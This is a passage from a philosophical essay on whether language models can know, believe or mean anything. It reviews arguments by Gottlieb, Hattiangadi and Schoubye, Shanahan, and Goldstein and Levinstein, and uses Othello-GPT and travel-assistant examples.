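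Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that if models think at all, they think only by association, as someone who hears "salt" may think of pepper. Such transitions are neither rational nor irrational, and reasons cannot change them. For example, a man once bitten by a dog may tense up at the sight of a poodle even though he accepts that it is harmless.

This proposal would be a problem for the as-if account, because people who believe something use it as a premise, and merely associating two ideas does not involve doing that. However, an assistant that reads one notice about opening hours and rearranges a whole trip seems to be responding to a reason. The line between association and inference also may not be sharp. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss Cameron Buckner's theory that inference is a refined kind of association. His example is lions that have learned to attack giraffes, which are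 normally too dangerous, when the giraffes' legs are trapped in sand. If that counts as inference, a system could reason by association and still rely on what it has learned.

### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them.

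Their main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, so what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention and not on how others understood her.

Many other words work in a similar way. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a 130 cm five-year-old, but only if the speaker means tall for his age. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so we need to know which dialect the speaker intends to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from these cases to argue that any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else, and that speakers' intentions are part of what ties it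 to one meaning.

A defender of models could reply that models borrow their meanings from the people whose writing they learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing is possible. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her report means whatever the speaker meant. But they think such borrowing is rare with ambiguous words. It would also be hard for a model, because it learned "bat" from zoologists and cricketers alike.

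This argument is most damaging to Cappelen and Dever, because a model that produces a meaningless string has not answered a question. It does not directly rule out knowledge or belief, which chimpanzees can have without producing any sentences. The claim that models lack intentions comes closer to ruling them out, since one reason for it is that text gives a model no information about the things words refer to. That reason would fail if we could show that a model knows something about the flying kind of bat.

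The reversed order therefore helps here, provided that the evidence of knowledge does not come from what the model says. An assistant that controls cameras in a barn and switches off the lights when the bats come in to roost would give us such evidence through its behaviour. This would remove one obstacle to saying that the assistant *intends* something by the word "bat", though it would not establish that it does.

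Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's meaningless outputs. People learn a tree's age from its rings in a similar way. Their claim also supports Adam the atomist, since it allows a model to be a useful source of knowledge without having any itself.

### Shanahan on Bob and BOT

In a paper written in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Shanahan compares Bob, a human, with BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model. Alice asks both which country is south of Rwanda, and both correctly answer Burundi. Shanahan thinks only Bob really knew this, though Alice can casually say that both did.

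He considers the bare model and the whole system separately. The bare model only predicts text. At most it knows that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, and he calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, he says, someone may know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*. The comparison shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a system with the first kind must lack the second, since Bob has both.

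Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He answers no for BOT, because it cannot check its words against the world and cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. He leaves open that later systems might have beliefs. Many assistants can now look things up, run programs and correct themselves when the results show a mistake, so the first reason no longer applies to them as it did to BOT.

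He denies BOT both knowledge and belief for the same reasons, so starting with knowledge does not avoid his argument. But Williamson gives us grounds to question how strict the argument's requirements are. On Williamson's view, a baby can know things before it can use the word "true". If knowing comes before the ability to talk about truth, we cannot infer that a system knows nothing from its failure to use "true" as people do.

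### Representations and dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein ask specifically whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with existing theories of the mind and check whether models meet the conditions these theories set, whereas Cappelen and Dever begin with what users observe. They find strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world. Models meet five conditions drawn from different theories:

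- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the models do.
- Models use them in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- The states arose through a process of selection, which in this case was training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included no board or rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. Probes on its internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board.

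This case avoids a difficulty with models trained on ordinary text, which can contain errors such as a wrong date for a lighthouse. A complete list of legal moves determines where every piece is, so a state that correctly reflects the moves cannot be wrong about the board. Even so, a system can represent a board without believing anything about it.

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have these inconclusive. They say the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive.

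Their doubt is about belief and desire rather than knowledge, and defining belief from knowledge does not remove it. On the as-if account, a model that believes something is disposed to treat it as it treats what it knows. Suppose a travel assistant leaves the Prado out of one Monday plan and includes it in the next, although nothing relevant has changed. If it is just as erratic about museums whose closing days it has learned correctly, it has no settled way of treating what it knows, so there is nothing to compare its treatment of the Prado with.
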